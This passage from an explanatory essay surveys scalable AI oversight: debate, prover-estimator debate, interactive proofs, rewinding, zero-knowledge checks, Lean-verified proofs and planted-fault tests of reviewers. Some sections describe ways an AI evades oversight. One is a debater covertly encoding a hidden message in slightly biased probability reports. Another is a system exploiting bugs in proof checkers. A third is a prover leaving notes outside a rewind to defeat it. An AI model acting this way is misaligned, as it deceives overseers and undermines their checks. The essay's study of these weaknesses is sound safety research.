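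The finding comes from the researchers' own experience with a small set of questions. They don't report how often the tactic fooled judges, and Barnes said in reply to a comment that they hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the errors. But the judges weren't careless, since they had to answer all five critical reasoning questions correctly to take part. They also had to get at least one easy physics question wrong.

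This difficulty arises because experts often know things for reasons they can't explain step by step. A physicist who has solved hundreds of problems may sense that an opponent's approach is needlessly messy, but a judge who has solved none can't check that feeling. Barnes thought debate would probably work badly for knowledge that comes from noticing patterns in many cases. She and Christiano concluded that people should trust an argument only if they could find its errors by looking in random places. This is possible if the argument is short enough to search, or if it is robust, meaning that its conclusion would be false only if the argument contained many errors.

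### Why amplification has the same limit

Barnes argued briefly in another reply that amplification has an equivalent problem, even though it has no opponent who tries to hide an error. The person at the top, or the model that imitates her, may split a question into subquestions that the model doesn't know how to answer.

Suppose a tree of honest reviewers has to decide whether RSA-2048 is prime, and the root reviewer divides the possible factors into a million ranges. Each reviewer searches one range for an hour, finds nothing and reports that it probably contains no factor. All but one of them are right, but the root wrongly concludes that the number is prime. In the unlimited tree of HCH, reviewers could keep dividing the ranges until each was small enough to search completely, so the answer would be correct. A distilled model answers without building that tree, so it can be right about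 almost every range and still be wrong about whether the number is prime.

From the top, this tree looks like one that used a good division and reached a correct answer. Barnes argued that people can't always tell the two apart without unpacking the whole tree, which is the work amplification was supposed to save. She and Christiano said the problem might be an important quantitative limit on both debate and amplification. People might still use either method to check arguments too long for one person, but not arguments that are enormous compared with the computing power used in training.

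### Writing out every step

The critic's task becomes much easier if the defender has to write down the entire argument in steps that a person could check. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, proved how much human effort this saves. They represent the person by a human-judgment oracle, a mathematical stand-in that gives a yes-or-no answer to any question. The argument is a computation with T steps, some of which put a question to the oracle. In the simplest version:

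1. The defender writes out all T steps, including a prediction of what a person would answer to each question.
2. The critic reads them and names one step as wrong.
3. A person checks that step and nothing else.

The number of human judgments therefore stays the same however long the argument is. An honest AI system needs to do only slightly more work than the computation requires, and it wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. Obfuscation fails because the critic can predict a person's answer at every step, so it can find the error by reading through the argument.

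People don't always agree, so the researchers also allow the oracle's answers to vary at random. In their example, an AI system reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves out one study because it has a clear flaw. The system has to predict what share of people would agree, say three-quarters. If the critic disputes the prediction, human raters look at the study, and the defender wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to three-quarters. The raters learn something about that study, but not whether caffeine helps or how the other studies fit together.

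This version works well only if the final answer doesn't depend too heavily on small differences in human opinion. Suppose that changing every probability in the oracle's answers by at most δ changes the probability of the final answer by less than Kδ. The number of human answers needed then grows with K². In the worst case K grows in proportion to T, and the procedure saves human effort only if K is much smaller than the square root of T. Even a constant number can be large. With K = 1, the published procedure checks a disputed step with

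192 × 150² × ln 100 ≈ 20 million

human answers. That figure comes from the needs of the proof, and a practical version would presumably settle for far fewer, with a weaker guarantee.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that the oracle represents correct human judgement and that both AI systems can predict it very accurately. They leave open what happens if people answer some of the questions wrongly. If nurses consistently underrate a certain risk, two systems that predict nurses' judgements perfectly will both rate the risk as small, and the critic will have nothing to dispute.

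The other problem is the length of the written argument. An AI system may reach a conclusion in a few steps by using patterns it learned in training, while a version that a person could check would be too long to write. Barnes made a similar point in 2020, when a commenter suggested written arguments. She thought the idea was good and close to how people would run debates in practice, but that it covered only arguments short enough for the debaters to write down. That would include the hospital's plan, since an AI system can easily write a few thousand pages of justification. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) uses a single prover and no critic, an approach that the next section covers.

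### Making the critic estimate instead of search

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, return to recursive debate, so that nobody has to write out the whole argument. They no longer require the critic to find the error. One AI system, the prover, makes the argument, and another, the estimator, only states how likely each part is to be true. A round works as follows:

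1. The prover divides the claim into subclaims.
2. The estimator gives a probability for each subclaim.
3. The prover picks a subclaim on which it thinks the estimator is wrong, and says whether the probability is too high or too low.
4. The next round deals with that subclaim. In the last round, a person judges it.

The prover gains points if the estimator's later probabilities, or the person's final answer, differ from the earlier estimate in the direction the prover predicted. The estimator loses the same number of points. The points at stake increase each round, so an honest prover can make up for earlier losses once the estimator is shown to be wrong.

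Suppose a dishonest prover presents ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither it nor the estimator knows which. The estimator gives each a 10% chance of being false. The prover has to pick one, and it will probably pick a true one, on which the estimator is off by only ten percentage points. If the prover does the same in the next round, the estimator will probably be off by one point. The prover gains almost nothing because it doesn't know where its own error is. The shared ignorance that helps a dishonest prover in an ordinary recursive debate therefore helps the estimator here.

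The proof shows that for every prover there is an estimator, with not too much more computing power, whose probabilities the prover can't distinguish from the truth on average. A prover that often lies will therefore score worse than an honest one. This result holds only on average over many questions, so it doesn't guarantee the right verdict on a particular plan. The estimator must also suit the prover it faces. The researchers prove that a suitable one exists by describing a training procedure that nobody could run, since each step uses the true answers. They hope that ordinary training would find an equally good estimator, but this needs to be tested by experiment. The estimator's size also grows steeply with the number of subclaims per round. One factor in it is 2²ᑫ for q subclaims, which is about a million for ten and a trillion for twenty.

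As in any recursive debate, the person at the end judges one small claim and never learns why the main claim is true. The proof again assumes that the person's answers are correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave the problem of systematic human errors to later work.

### Why a correct argument can still lose

An honest prover can be sure of winning only if its argument is stable, meaning that errors in the subclaims cause only limited error in the conclusion. If the estimator's probability for every subclaim is off by at most a small ε, its probability for the conclusion must be off by at most ρε, where ρ is a fixed number that should be small.

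An argument in which everything has to be right is very unstable. Suppose the hospital's plan is safe if all 40 parts are safe, and they are. The estimator says that each part is 98% likely to be safe, independently of the others, so the chance for the plan is

0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 45%.

The prover has the correct answer, which is that the plan is safe. The estimate for the whole plan was 55 percentage points too low, but for any one part the prover picks, it can show only that the estimate was two points too low. The procedure therefore can't reliably reward the prover for telling the truth here, even if both systems have the correct answer. If it rewarded such arguments, it would also reward dishonest ones with a single hidden error, because a few checks can't distinguish the two.

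Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as a loss of usefulness but not of safety, because a dishonest prover gains nothing from an unstable argument. A hospital that had to reject most good plans might consider the loss more serious than they do. For mathematical claims, where one wrong step invalidates the whole argument, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using proofs that a computer can check and keeping debate for conclusions that rest on many pieces of evidence.

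The main theorem in the first version contained an error. The researchers corrected it in a version dated 23 July 2026, which adds Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun as authors. The original stability condition measured the error in each subclaim's probability given the answers to earlier subclaims, and it required errors to shrink at every level (ρ below 1). The corrected condition measures the error in each subclaim's overall probability and lets errors grow, but the number of debates needed to get a useful training signal rises to about ρᵈ, where d is the number of rounds.

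The kind of probability the condition uses matters because subclaims can fail together. When three reviewers were each wrong 1% of the time and their mistakes were independent, a majority vote cut the error to about 0.03%. If three subclaims with the same error rate always fail in pairs, with each pair equally likely, the majority is wrong 1.5% of the time, which is more often than any single subclaim. Before the correction, the researchers proposed making arguments stable by taking a vote among many independent pieces of evidence, but they warned that the debate doesn't check whether the evidence is independent. Often it isn't, as with the AI judges described earlier.

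### Checking at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) describes a simpler procedure that handles the same class of arguments. The prover divides its claim into subclaims and says which are true. If the critic then shows that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the subclaims, the prover loses at once. Otherwise, the critic picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues with that subclaim.

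In one example, a modelling assumption counts as justified if most of the published papers on it are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and the prover says that 66 of them are correct and support the assumption. If the assumption is in fact unjustified, at least 17 of those 66 claims must be false, so a critic who knows nothing about the papers can pick one of the 66 at random and have at least a one in four chance of finding a false claim. But if the prover says that only 50 papers qualify, a single false claim would reverse the majority, and the critic might have to check all 50 to find it.

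Li and colleagues measure this sensitivity with a quantity equivalent to the corrected version of stability. It is 4 in the example with two-thirds of the papers, and n for an argument in which all n subclaims must be true. If the sensitivity is at most ρ and the debate has d rounds, each debate catches a false answer with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and four rounds, this bound is 1 in 256, so about 1,200 repetitions would catch a false answer 99% of the time. The full argument, with 99 subclaims at every branch, would have 96 million claims at the bottom.

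The guarantee is also stronger than the one for prover-estimator debate. It holds for each question instead of on average, and honesty is the best strategy for either side whatever the other does. This makes it more relevant to a board deciding on a single plan.

Li and colleagues also proved that no method can do much better in this setting. If the best available argument has a sensitivity of ρ at every step, any method that can only ask people questions and read their answers needs a number of questions that grows in proportion to ρᵈ. This holds even if an honest critic helps the judge and both can see the whole argument. To get round the limit, a method would have to use the inner workings of human judgement, and the researchers think it implausible that anyone could read those like a program's code. The theory has therefore made Barnes and Christiano's 2020 conclusion more exact without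 overturning it.

The human answers again have to be correct, and so does the rule that leads from the subclaims to the conclusion. Everyone must accept this rule before the debate starts, and people must be able to check it. This is a serious condition for the hospital, because if the rule is that the plan is safe whenever each part would be safe in the hospital as it is today, every subclaim can be true while parts 9 and 22 still stop the pumps. Barnes and Christiano had allowed for this problem in their physics debates by letting the debaters dispute whether the answers to the smaller questions supported the answer to the larger one.

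A board can sometimes make an argument less sensitive to undetected mistakes by changing the plan so that more of its steps have backups. If nurses could also get drugs from a locked trolley or the ward next door, an undetected mistake about the cabinet's battery would do much less harm.

### A correct verdict with a slant

A debate can reach the right verdict and still mislead the person who reads it. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The bridge is unsafe, and the debater who says so deserves to win. But this debater also wants the judge to believe that neglected maintenance caused the damage, although the debate is not about the cause. To argue that the bridge is unsafe, it can choose the evidence that also points to poor maintenance.

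Their proofs cover only the version of doubly-efficient debate in which human answers vary at random. At each step the defender reports a probability, and the critic has to tolerate small errors because it can only estimate the true value from samples. The defender can use this tolerance to send a message by making every report slightly too high if some hidden fact is true and slightly too low if it is false.

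With K = 1, if each report is shifted by less than 1/2,400, or about 0.04 percentage points, the defender's chance of winning against an honest critic stays within about 1.4 percentage points of the probability that the computation itself outputs yes. But the record's information about the hidden fact grows at least in proportion to the number of steps times the square of the shift, until the record contains a substantial share of all there is to know about that fact. For a shift of 1/2,400, this takes something like 2,400², or about six million, steps. Larger shifts would reveal the fact sooner, but the critic would be more likely to notice them.

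Holland and colleagues propose letting the critic also complain about a trend. If the reports over the last W steps are too high or too low on average, the defender loses, even if no single report is far enough off to count as an error. A window of 256 steps is enough to catch a shift of 1/2,400. An honest defender with a correct claim still wins at least 60% of the time, while one that uses the shift wins less than 1% of the time. The judge has to check more, and the guarantee covers only this way of sending a message, so the rule wouldn't stop the debater in the bridge example from choosing its evidence.

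These theorems measure how much information the record contains about the hidden fact, not whether a reader would notice or believe it. They assume the human answers honestly sample what people think, so the slant comes entirely from the AI system. The person gets a correct verdict after checking at most a few steps, but the defender may have chosen the impression they come away with.

How much this matters to the hospital's board depends on what it wants from the debate. The verdict remains equally good evidence of safety. But if the defender always illustrates its points with one manufacturer's pumps, the board may come away with the right view of the plan and an unjustified preference for that manufacturer, even if every example is true. That preference could affect its next purchase. A board that reads the debate to understand the plan could ask a different AI system, or a person with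 no stake in the outcome, to list the true and relevant facts that neither side mentioned.

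## Accepting a claim by checking it instead of understanding it

Debate works only if at least one of the two AI systems argues for the truth. An interactive proof needs only one system, and the person checking its claim doesn't have to trust it. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs in the 1980s. A prover, who may be lying and have unlimited computing power, tries to convince a much weaker verifier that a claim is true. The verifier asks questions, usually chosen partly at random, and then accepts or rejects the claim. The procedure is sound if false claims rarely pass, whatever the prover does, and complete if true claims usually pass.

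Suppose an electrician tells a hospital porter that two cables are different, but they look identical to the porter. The porter takes them behind a screen, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, brings them out and asks the electrician whether they were swapped. If the cables were identical, the electrician could only guess, and he would give ten right answers in a row about once in a thousand attempts. After ten right answers, the porter has good reason to believe that the cables differ, but he still can't see how.

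### Forty requirements and a matrix product

Random questions are sometimes a waste of effort. Suppose the hospital's plan is safe if it meets 40 separate requirements, and it fails exactly one. The board repeatedly draws a requirement at random, checks it and puts it back. The chance of missing the fault in n draws is

(39/40)ⁿ,

which first falls below 5% at n = 119. Checking all 40 once would be cheaper and would certainly find the fault. Setting aside the requirements already checked doesn't help much, because the board would still have to check 38 of the 40 to bring the chance of a miss down to 5%.

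In 1977 the computer scientist Rusins Freivalds published a test that does far better on a different kind of claim. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and multiplying two matrices with 1,000 rows and columns in the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications. Suppose an AI system says that the product of A and B is C. Once it has committed itself to C, the verifier can do the following:

1. Toss a coin for each of the 1,000 columns and write the results as a list, t, of ones and zeros.
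2. Calculate Ct, which adds up the columns of C that got a one.
3. Calculate Bt and then A(Bt), which gives the same sum for the true product without working out the product itself.
4. Reject C if the two sums differ.

If C is correct, the two sums always agree. If it isn't, at least one column contains an error. Whatever the other coins show, including that column changes the difference between the sums by the size of the error, so the difference can't be zero both with the column and without it. Each round therefore catches any error at least half the time. Five rounds with fresh coins have at most a 1 in 32 chance (about 3%) of missing it, and they take at most 15 million multiplications.

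Checking entries at random would almost certainly miss a single wrong number among the million in C. Freivalds' test detects it because each round mixes about half the columns into one sum, and an error in any of them can change the total. Nobody knows how to combine twenty randomly chosen parts of the hospital's plan into one short check that would probably fail if any of them contained a mistake, so a fault in one requirement shows up only when somebody checks that requirement.

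### When the person checking makes mistakes

Freivalds' guarantee assumes that the verifier does the arithmetic correctly. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, drop this assumption. In their procedure, a person questions an AI system about a fixed claim and rejects it as soon as a check fails. Each passed check multiplies a score, which starts at 1, by 1/r, where

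r = 1 − c(1 − q).

Here q is an upper limit on the chance that a false claim passes a correctly performed check, and c is a lower limit on the chance that the person performs the check correctly. The formula pessimistically assumes that a false claim always passes a bungled check. She accepts the claim when the score reaches 1/δ, and rejects it if she runs out of time first.

Zhang and colleagues prove two theorems about this procedure:

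- The chance that she ever accepts a false claim is at most δ, however the AI system adapts its answers.
- To find the guaranteed chance that she accepts a true claim, take for each round the chance that the AI system answers adequately, times the chance that she checks the answer correctly, and multiply the results together. This holds as long as she has time for enough rounds to reach the threshold.

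More checks therefore reduce the chance of approving a false claim but increase the chance of rejecting a true one. The table shows this trade-off for a 20-by-20 matrix product. The aim is to accept at most 5% of false claims and at least 90% of true ones. The person has the same total effort available in every row of the table, and her reliability is an assumption.

| Method | False claim accepted, at most | True claim accepted, at least |
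|---|---|---|
| Multiply everything out once | 6.2% | 93.8% |
| Four rounds of Freivalds' test | 6.5% | 92.9% |
| Five rounds | 3.3% | 91.1% |
| Six rounds | 1.7% | 86.6% |

Using five rounds is the only option that meets both targets. Multiplying everything out would be a perfect check if she never made a mistake, but the long calculation gives her more chances to make one. In general, many small checks beat one large check only if each is so much easier that the gain in reliability makes up for having less time per check and more chances to go wrong. If multiplying everything out were half as taxing as the researchers assume, it would also meet both targets.

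Human error makes random checking even less useful in the researchers' example of a conference schedule with 100 requirements, such as that no speaker has to be in two rooms at once. If the organiser carries out 90% of checks correctly, the schedule must pass 332 random checks to bring the risk of a false approval down to 5%. With that many chances for error, there is no useful guarantee that a good schedule would be approved, so it would be better to go through the list once.

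No people took part in this research, so nobody has measured how reliably a person carries out such checks. The research did include simulations in which a weaker AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6. On graduate-level science questions, Haiku accepted 15% of Sonnet's wrong first answers unchanged and 67% of the right ones. On the much harder questions in Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 32% of the wrong ones and only 25% of the right ones. Haiku chose its own questions instead of running checks with a known chance of catching an error, so the theorems don't cover these results. The results do suggest that a verifier that only asks for explanations can be useless, or worse, once the subject is beyond it.

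A board that wants the guarantee has to justify the value of c for its own reviewers. An average success rate isn't enough, because the limit must hold even if the AI system gives accurate answers in a form that is hard to check.

### One AI system and many human judgements

Adi Shamir proved in a 1992 paper that a single prover can use an interactive proof to convince a verifier of any true answer in PSPACE, the same class of problems that debate covers. His method requires a mathematical description of the whole calculation because it uses the calculation's internal structure, much as Freivalds' test uses the fact that columns add up. A step that relies on a person's judgment has no such structure, so researchers turned to debate, which still works when the calculation includes questions to a human-judgment oracle.

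*How to Avoid Debate*, by Liyan Chen, Yael Tauman Kalai and Zoe Xi, returns to a single prover. No method can do this efficiently for every calculation. If the result depends on every human answer being right, and the answers follow no pattern, the verifier has to check them all. Chen, Kalai and Xi therefore consider robust calculations, whose result stays the same even if a small share, ε, of the human answers are wrong. One of their procedures works as follows:

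1. The AI system carries out the whole calculation and lists every question that it would put to a person, with the answer.
2. It sends the verifier a short code calculated from the list. It can't later change an entry without the code giving it away, unless it can break the cryptography.
3. It proves, by a standard cryptographic method, that the listed answers lead to the claimed result.
4. The verifier picks entries at random and asks people those questions.

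If the claimed result is false, more than a share ε of the listed answers must be wrong, because fewer errors couldn't have changed the result. With ε = 5%, people need to judge only 59 randomly chosen answers to bring the chance of missing every error below 5%, whether the list contains a thousand answers or a billion. Random sampling replaces the critic, so nobody has to assume that a second AI system is honest and equally capable.

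A plan that must meet every requirement is not robust in this sense. With 10,000 requirements, a single wrong answer could hide a fatal fault, and the verifier would need about 30,000 random draws to have a 95% chance of finding it. Chen, Kalai and Xi suggest making tasks robust by rephrasing questions or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This helps with random slips, but it can't detect mistakes that most people share, because the procedure treats human answers as correct, as the debate proofs do.

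The researchers also describe a case in which one question is enough, provided the oracle's answers follow a polynomial of limited degree. Two different polynomials of this kind can agree at only a few points, so checking a single random point will almost certainly reveal a false list. A database can be extended mathematically to fit such a polynomial, but there is no reason to think that nurses' judgements follow one.

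In both cases, somebody must describe the calculation, including which questions to ask and how to combine the answers, before the checking starts. The paper leaves open what to do when people can't describe how to perform the task. That may be the usual situation with a plan that nobody understands.

### Restoring the AI system to an earlier state

A human witness remembers earlier questions and can adjust later answers to fit, but an AI model can be reset so that it doesn't remember them. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) lets the verifier save the prover's state, ask a question, restore the saved state and ask a different one. OpenAI's physics debates used a similar method for cross-examination. In the paper's method, the prover computes a long list of answers but doesn't send it. The verifier then asks for individual entries, each time restoring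 the prover to its state just after it finished the list. Each answer can depend only on the entry requested, so the effect is the same as if the prover had fixed the whole list in advance.

This replaces the cryptography, and the guarantee holds even against a prover with unlimited computing power. After the verifier has read the description of the calculation once, the time it needs depends mainly on the length of the input and output and on how robust the calculation is. The method still works only for robust calculations.

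Guan and colleagues tested it with a program that recognises handwritten digits. The program sees only six pixels of an image at a time and is right 59% of the time. The calculation took a majority vote of the program's answers on many such views. The largest version needed 67 million answers, of which the verifier typically checked about 76, with a less than one-in-a-trillion chance of accepting a false result. But 76 checks are enough for that only if the calculation is extremely robust, so that about 31% of the answers could be wrong without changing the vote. The verifier saved time only when the calculation needed more than about seven million answers. At the largest size, it took an eighth as long as doing the whole calculation directly. The test used a program in place of the human judge, so it provides little evidence of how people would perform.

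The guarantee fails if the prover can store information somewhere that the verifier doesn't restore. An AI agent with access to a file, a web page or another copy of itself could leave notes about earlier questions. A board that used this method would have to cut the system off from all of these while it answered.

### Why checking can reveal the secret

Sometimes the verifier isn't allowed to see the evidence. A proof is zero knowledge if it convinces the verifier that a claim is true and reveals nothing else. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) gives the example of an AI system that judges from medical records whether an employee is fit to work at heights. The employer needs to know that the judgement is sound, but has no right to see the records. In another example, a company says that its secret molecule passes certain laboratory tests. Anyone who repeats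 the tests needs a sample, which would reveal the molecule's structure.

Chiesa and colleagues prove that no method can keep the secret in every case of this kind, even if the verifier may take as long as the original calculation. Their proof uses an imaginary table with a row for every possible molecule and a column for every test, filled in by coin tosses. The company claims that some molecule passes every test. A dishonest company could pick a molecule at random, pretend that it passed and then say exactly what an honest company would say. The verifier can expose the lie only by testing that molecule, so it must learn which one it is. Any method that catches liars must therefore also reveal honest companies' secrets to the verifier.

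A second AI system doesn't solve this. If both debaters know the secret, the dishonest one can reveal it, and if only the honest one knows it, the same argument applies. However, real test results are more predictable than coin tosses, because similar molecules often behave alike. The theorem rules out a method that works for every claim, but some claims may still allow a private check.

The researchers also offer a way round the problem. If the laboratory digitally signs each result, the company can prove that it holds signed results supporting its claim without showing them. The proof is quick to check and doesn't need an honest opponent or a robust calculation, but everyone must trust the signer. In the hospital, a ward doctor could sign her answers about individual patients, and the board could then confirm that the plan took all of them into account without seeing any records. The signature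 would show only that she gave the answers, so they could still be wrong.

### Seventeen million lines that nobody read

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's AI model, Claude. He published it without a paper, as 17 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres 2026), Alpöge explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. A person reading one line a second, day and night, would need 197 days to read the Lean version.

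The people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) covers four points:

- **The formal statement is right.** It was already part of Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
- **The code compiles.** Dozens of people ran it without errors.
- **The code proves that statement and not some other one.** Two independent tools compared the theorem at the end of the proof with Mathlib's version.
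- **The proof is valid.** Lean's kernel, the small program that has to approve every proof, accepted it. So did several checkers that other people had written in other programming languages.

In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Michael Rubinstein describes checking the proof at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled, and the proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. He also confirmed a version that colleagues of Alpöge had cut to 76,000 lines.

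The case for using several checkers had grown stronger that year. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that AI models had become very good at finding bugs in Lean's kernel and the other checkers. Some people worried that an AI system might exploit such a bug instead of doing the mathematics, although Breitner has not seen one try this without being asked. He had just built a checker that was formally proved unable to accept a false theorem, and the community used it on the Riemann proof.

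This is the clearest case of people rightly accepting something that none of them had read in full. They didn't have to trust Claude or Alpöge, just as the porter didn't have to trust the electrician. The porter relied on sampling, but here the computer checked every step. People are still working to understand the proof. Rubinstein's guide to it, a 265-page draft written with the help of AI models, still assumes 13 of the necessary claims. In the terms used earlier, mathematicians have about as good evidence as anyone could ask for, but hardly anyone can yet give the argument an informed endorsement.

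People still had to read the statement. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had proposed the four points eight days before the proof came out, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). He uses a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem to show how easily a formal statement can go wrong. The version states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. This is false in Lean because the natural numbers there include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. In October 2026 OpenAI released 290 mathematical papers with Lean code, and in about 38 cases the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that it did, but a reader who saw only that the code had passed could easily have assumed so.

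Some statements are also too long to take in at a glance. The company Axiom now has a machine-checked proof of the classification of the finite simple groups, the theorem whose original proof had a gap for twenty years. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Some of these define the 26 sporadic groups, which belong to no infinite family, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked those definitions.

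A written explanation that comes with a checked proof may not match it. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave an AI model a true statement about a polynomial, along with a proof that wrongly factorised x³ − x² − x + 1 as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). They asked the model to write the argument in Lean, and it returned a valid proof, having corrected the mistake without mentioning it. They also found mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. At one step the written proof assumes less than the Lean code does, so the code doesn't confirm that step as written. A checked theorem is true either way, but someone who studies the explanation to understand the theorem may be learning an argument that nobody has checked.

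### What would count as a successful plan

Mathematicians agree on what the Riemann hypothesis says, although nobody has proved it. The hospital has no similarly precise statement of what its plan must achieve. The board wants patients to stay safe, but a computer can't check the 600-page plan for safety until somebody specifies what "safe" rules out.

The board could formalise some of what it wants, such as a rule that every infusion pump in use always has a live socket or a charged battery. If the AI system also supplied a timetable of everything the plan does to sockets and batteries, a computer could check every minute of the project against this rule and find the clash between parts 9 and 22 without anyone having to compare them. For this one danger, the board would be a little like the mathematicians.

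It would still be weaker, because the timetable has to match conditions at the real hospital. A battery may be older than its label suggests, or the electricians may start late. Someone has to check these things at the hospital, because a proof checker can't.

The rule can also be wrong. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes an encryption program called FrodoKEM, for which every required proof succeeded even though the specification called for packing two bits into each number, which was correct only for the smallest version of the method. The program also passed its tests on that version, and the developers found the mistake only when they tested the larger ones. The rule about pumps has a similar flaw, since a plan that took every patient off their pump would satisfy it.

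*claimcheck* (Amster and Baker, 2026) looks for such mistakes by having an AI model translate the formal statement back into plain English without seeing the original request. Another model then checks whether the translation means the same thing as the request. The board could similarly show its formal rules to a nurse from another hospital and ask her what they guarantee. It could also ask her to invent the worst plan that satisfies every rule. Any bad plan she thinks of shows that a rule is missing, but the rules may still be incomplete if she can't think of one.

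Even a carefully written rule needs people to agree on it. An intensive care doctor may insist that no pump ever stops, while the engineers may say that this makes the work impossible and that a ten-minute stop is acceptable for a patient who is about to go home. A proof can't settle that disagreement, because it only shows whether the plan obeys the rule they choose.

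## Testing the overseer before relying on it

Formal rules cover only part of the hospital's plan, so the board needs to know how often its reviewers approve something unsafe. The what-if test can't show this, because each question points the reviewers towards a danger. Testers can measure it more directly by giving the reviewers plans containing faults that only the testers know about. The share of these plans that the reviewers approve is their miss rate for faults of that kind.

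Regulators already require such tests in other fields. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) gives two American examples. The Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' live X-ray feeds, and clinical laboratories must analyse samples with known but undisclosed results alongside patients' samples. Pistillo and colleagues want AI companies to test their human reviewers in the same way. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of AI activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. Outside testers have planted faults to test such monitors, but according to Pistillo and colleagues, nobody has published a comparable test of the human reviewers.

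### Planting the faults

The hospital could run its test on old plans that staff have already carried out safely:

1. Someone outside the tree makes a copy of each plan and puts one fault in most of them. Some faults should lie within one part, such as a battery that lasts one hour instead of four. Others should arise only from two or more parts together.
2. The tester leaves the remaining copies unchanged.
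3. The whole tree reviews every copy with its usual questions, time limits and AI help, and no reviewer sees the same plan twice.
4. The tester records the verdict, the reason for it, and the level at which any fault went unnoticed. If the nurse reports a weak battery and the pharmacist leaves it out of his summary, the tree has still missed it.
5. A named person withdraws the faulty copies so that nobody acts on them.

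The unchanged copies are necessary because a tree that rejects everything would have a miss rate of zero. The reasons matter because a reviewer may reject a faulty plan for something harmless. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026) describes a test that covered both points. The researchers planted 65 defects in copies of their software and made 69 other changes that contained no planted defect. Their checks stopped 64 of the 65 defects. An AI model then compared the reasons for 46 of the rejections with the planted defects, and 44 matched. Some of the other changes also drew objections, but most of these concerned real weaknesses. The hospital's tester should therefore read every objection to an unchanged plan before counting it as a false alarm.

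Some faults should be omissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewing systems. The systems found nearly everything in his first set, so he made the errors subtler, partly by deleting text. The best system then caught 71 errors, and the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, such as a deleted statement that the authors had reported every measure they took. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, although the best system made 512 comments on the ten papers. He also doesn't know whether his errors resemble those in real papers.

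### What 300 catches show

If the tree misses a share m of faults, its chance of catching n in a row is

(1 − m)ⁿ.

With a miss rate of 1%, the chance of catching 300 faults in a row is 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9%. So if the tree catches all 300, the board can be 95% confident that the tree's miss rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate after n faults and no misses is 3/n. The table gives the limit for some other results.

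| Faults planted | Faults missed | Miss rate is below (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 0 | 5.0% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 300 | 3 | 2.6% |

By the same calculation, Ought's one false approval in 25 false claims is consistent with a rate as high as 18%.

In the earlier example, one plan in ten was unsafe and the reviewers approved 95% of the safe ones. With a miss rate of 1%, only about one approved plan in 900 would be unsafe. This holds only if the real faults are like the planted ones. Catching 300 wrong battery figures doesn't show that the reviewers would catch interaction hazards. If the tester used six kinds of fault, with 50 of each, and the reviewers caught them all, the upper limit on the miss rate for any one kind would still be 5.8%.

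Few hospitals could find the time for 300 reviews. If each of the 46 reviewers spent an hour on every plan, they would need 13,800 hours, which is more than seven years of full-time work for one person. Thirty reviews are more realistic, but even if the reviewers missed nothing, their true miss rate could still be nearly 10%. A developer whose reviewers are AI models can run thousands of tests, although any human reviewers in the tree still limit the number. Putting ten faults in each plan would save time, but reviewers who found one would probably look harder for others.

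### Confident reviewers who miss the fault

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied how people miss planted faults. Thirty-six people each used an AI agent to write six short programs, two of which contained a silent defect that the automatic checks didn't detect. The participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, but they found and fixed the silent defect in only 28 of 71 cases. In 79% of the other cases, they rated their confidence in the program at 4 or 5 out of 5.

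In 65 of the 71 cases people did more than run the required checks, so carelessness doesn't fully explain the failures. Often they checked the wrong thing. One program was supposed to work out what a customer owed, but it ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. In 35 cases people produced evidence that could reveal the defect, but in five of those they didn't realise what it meant. A board therefore learns little from how sure its reviewers are or how many checks they ran.

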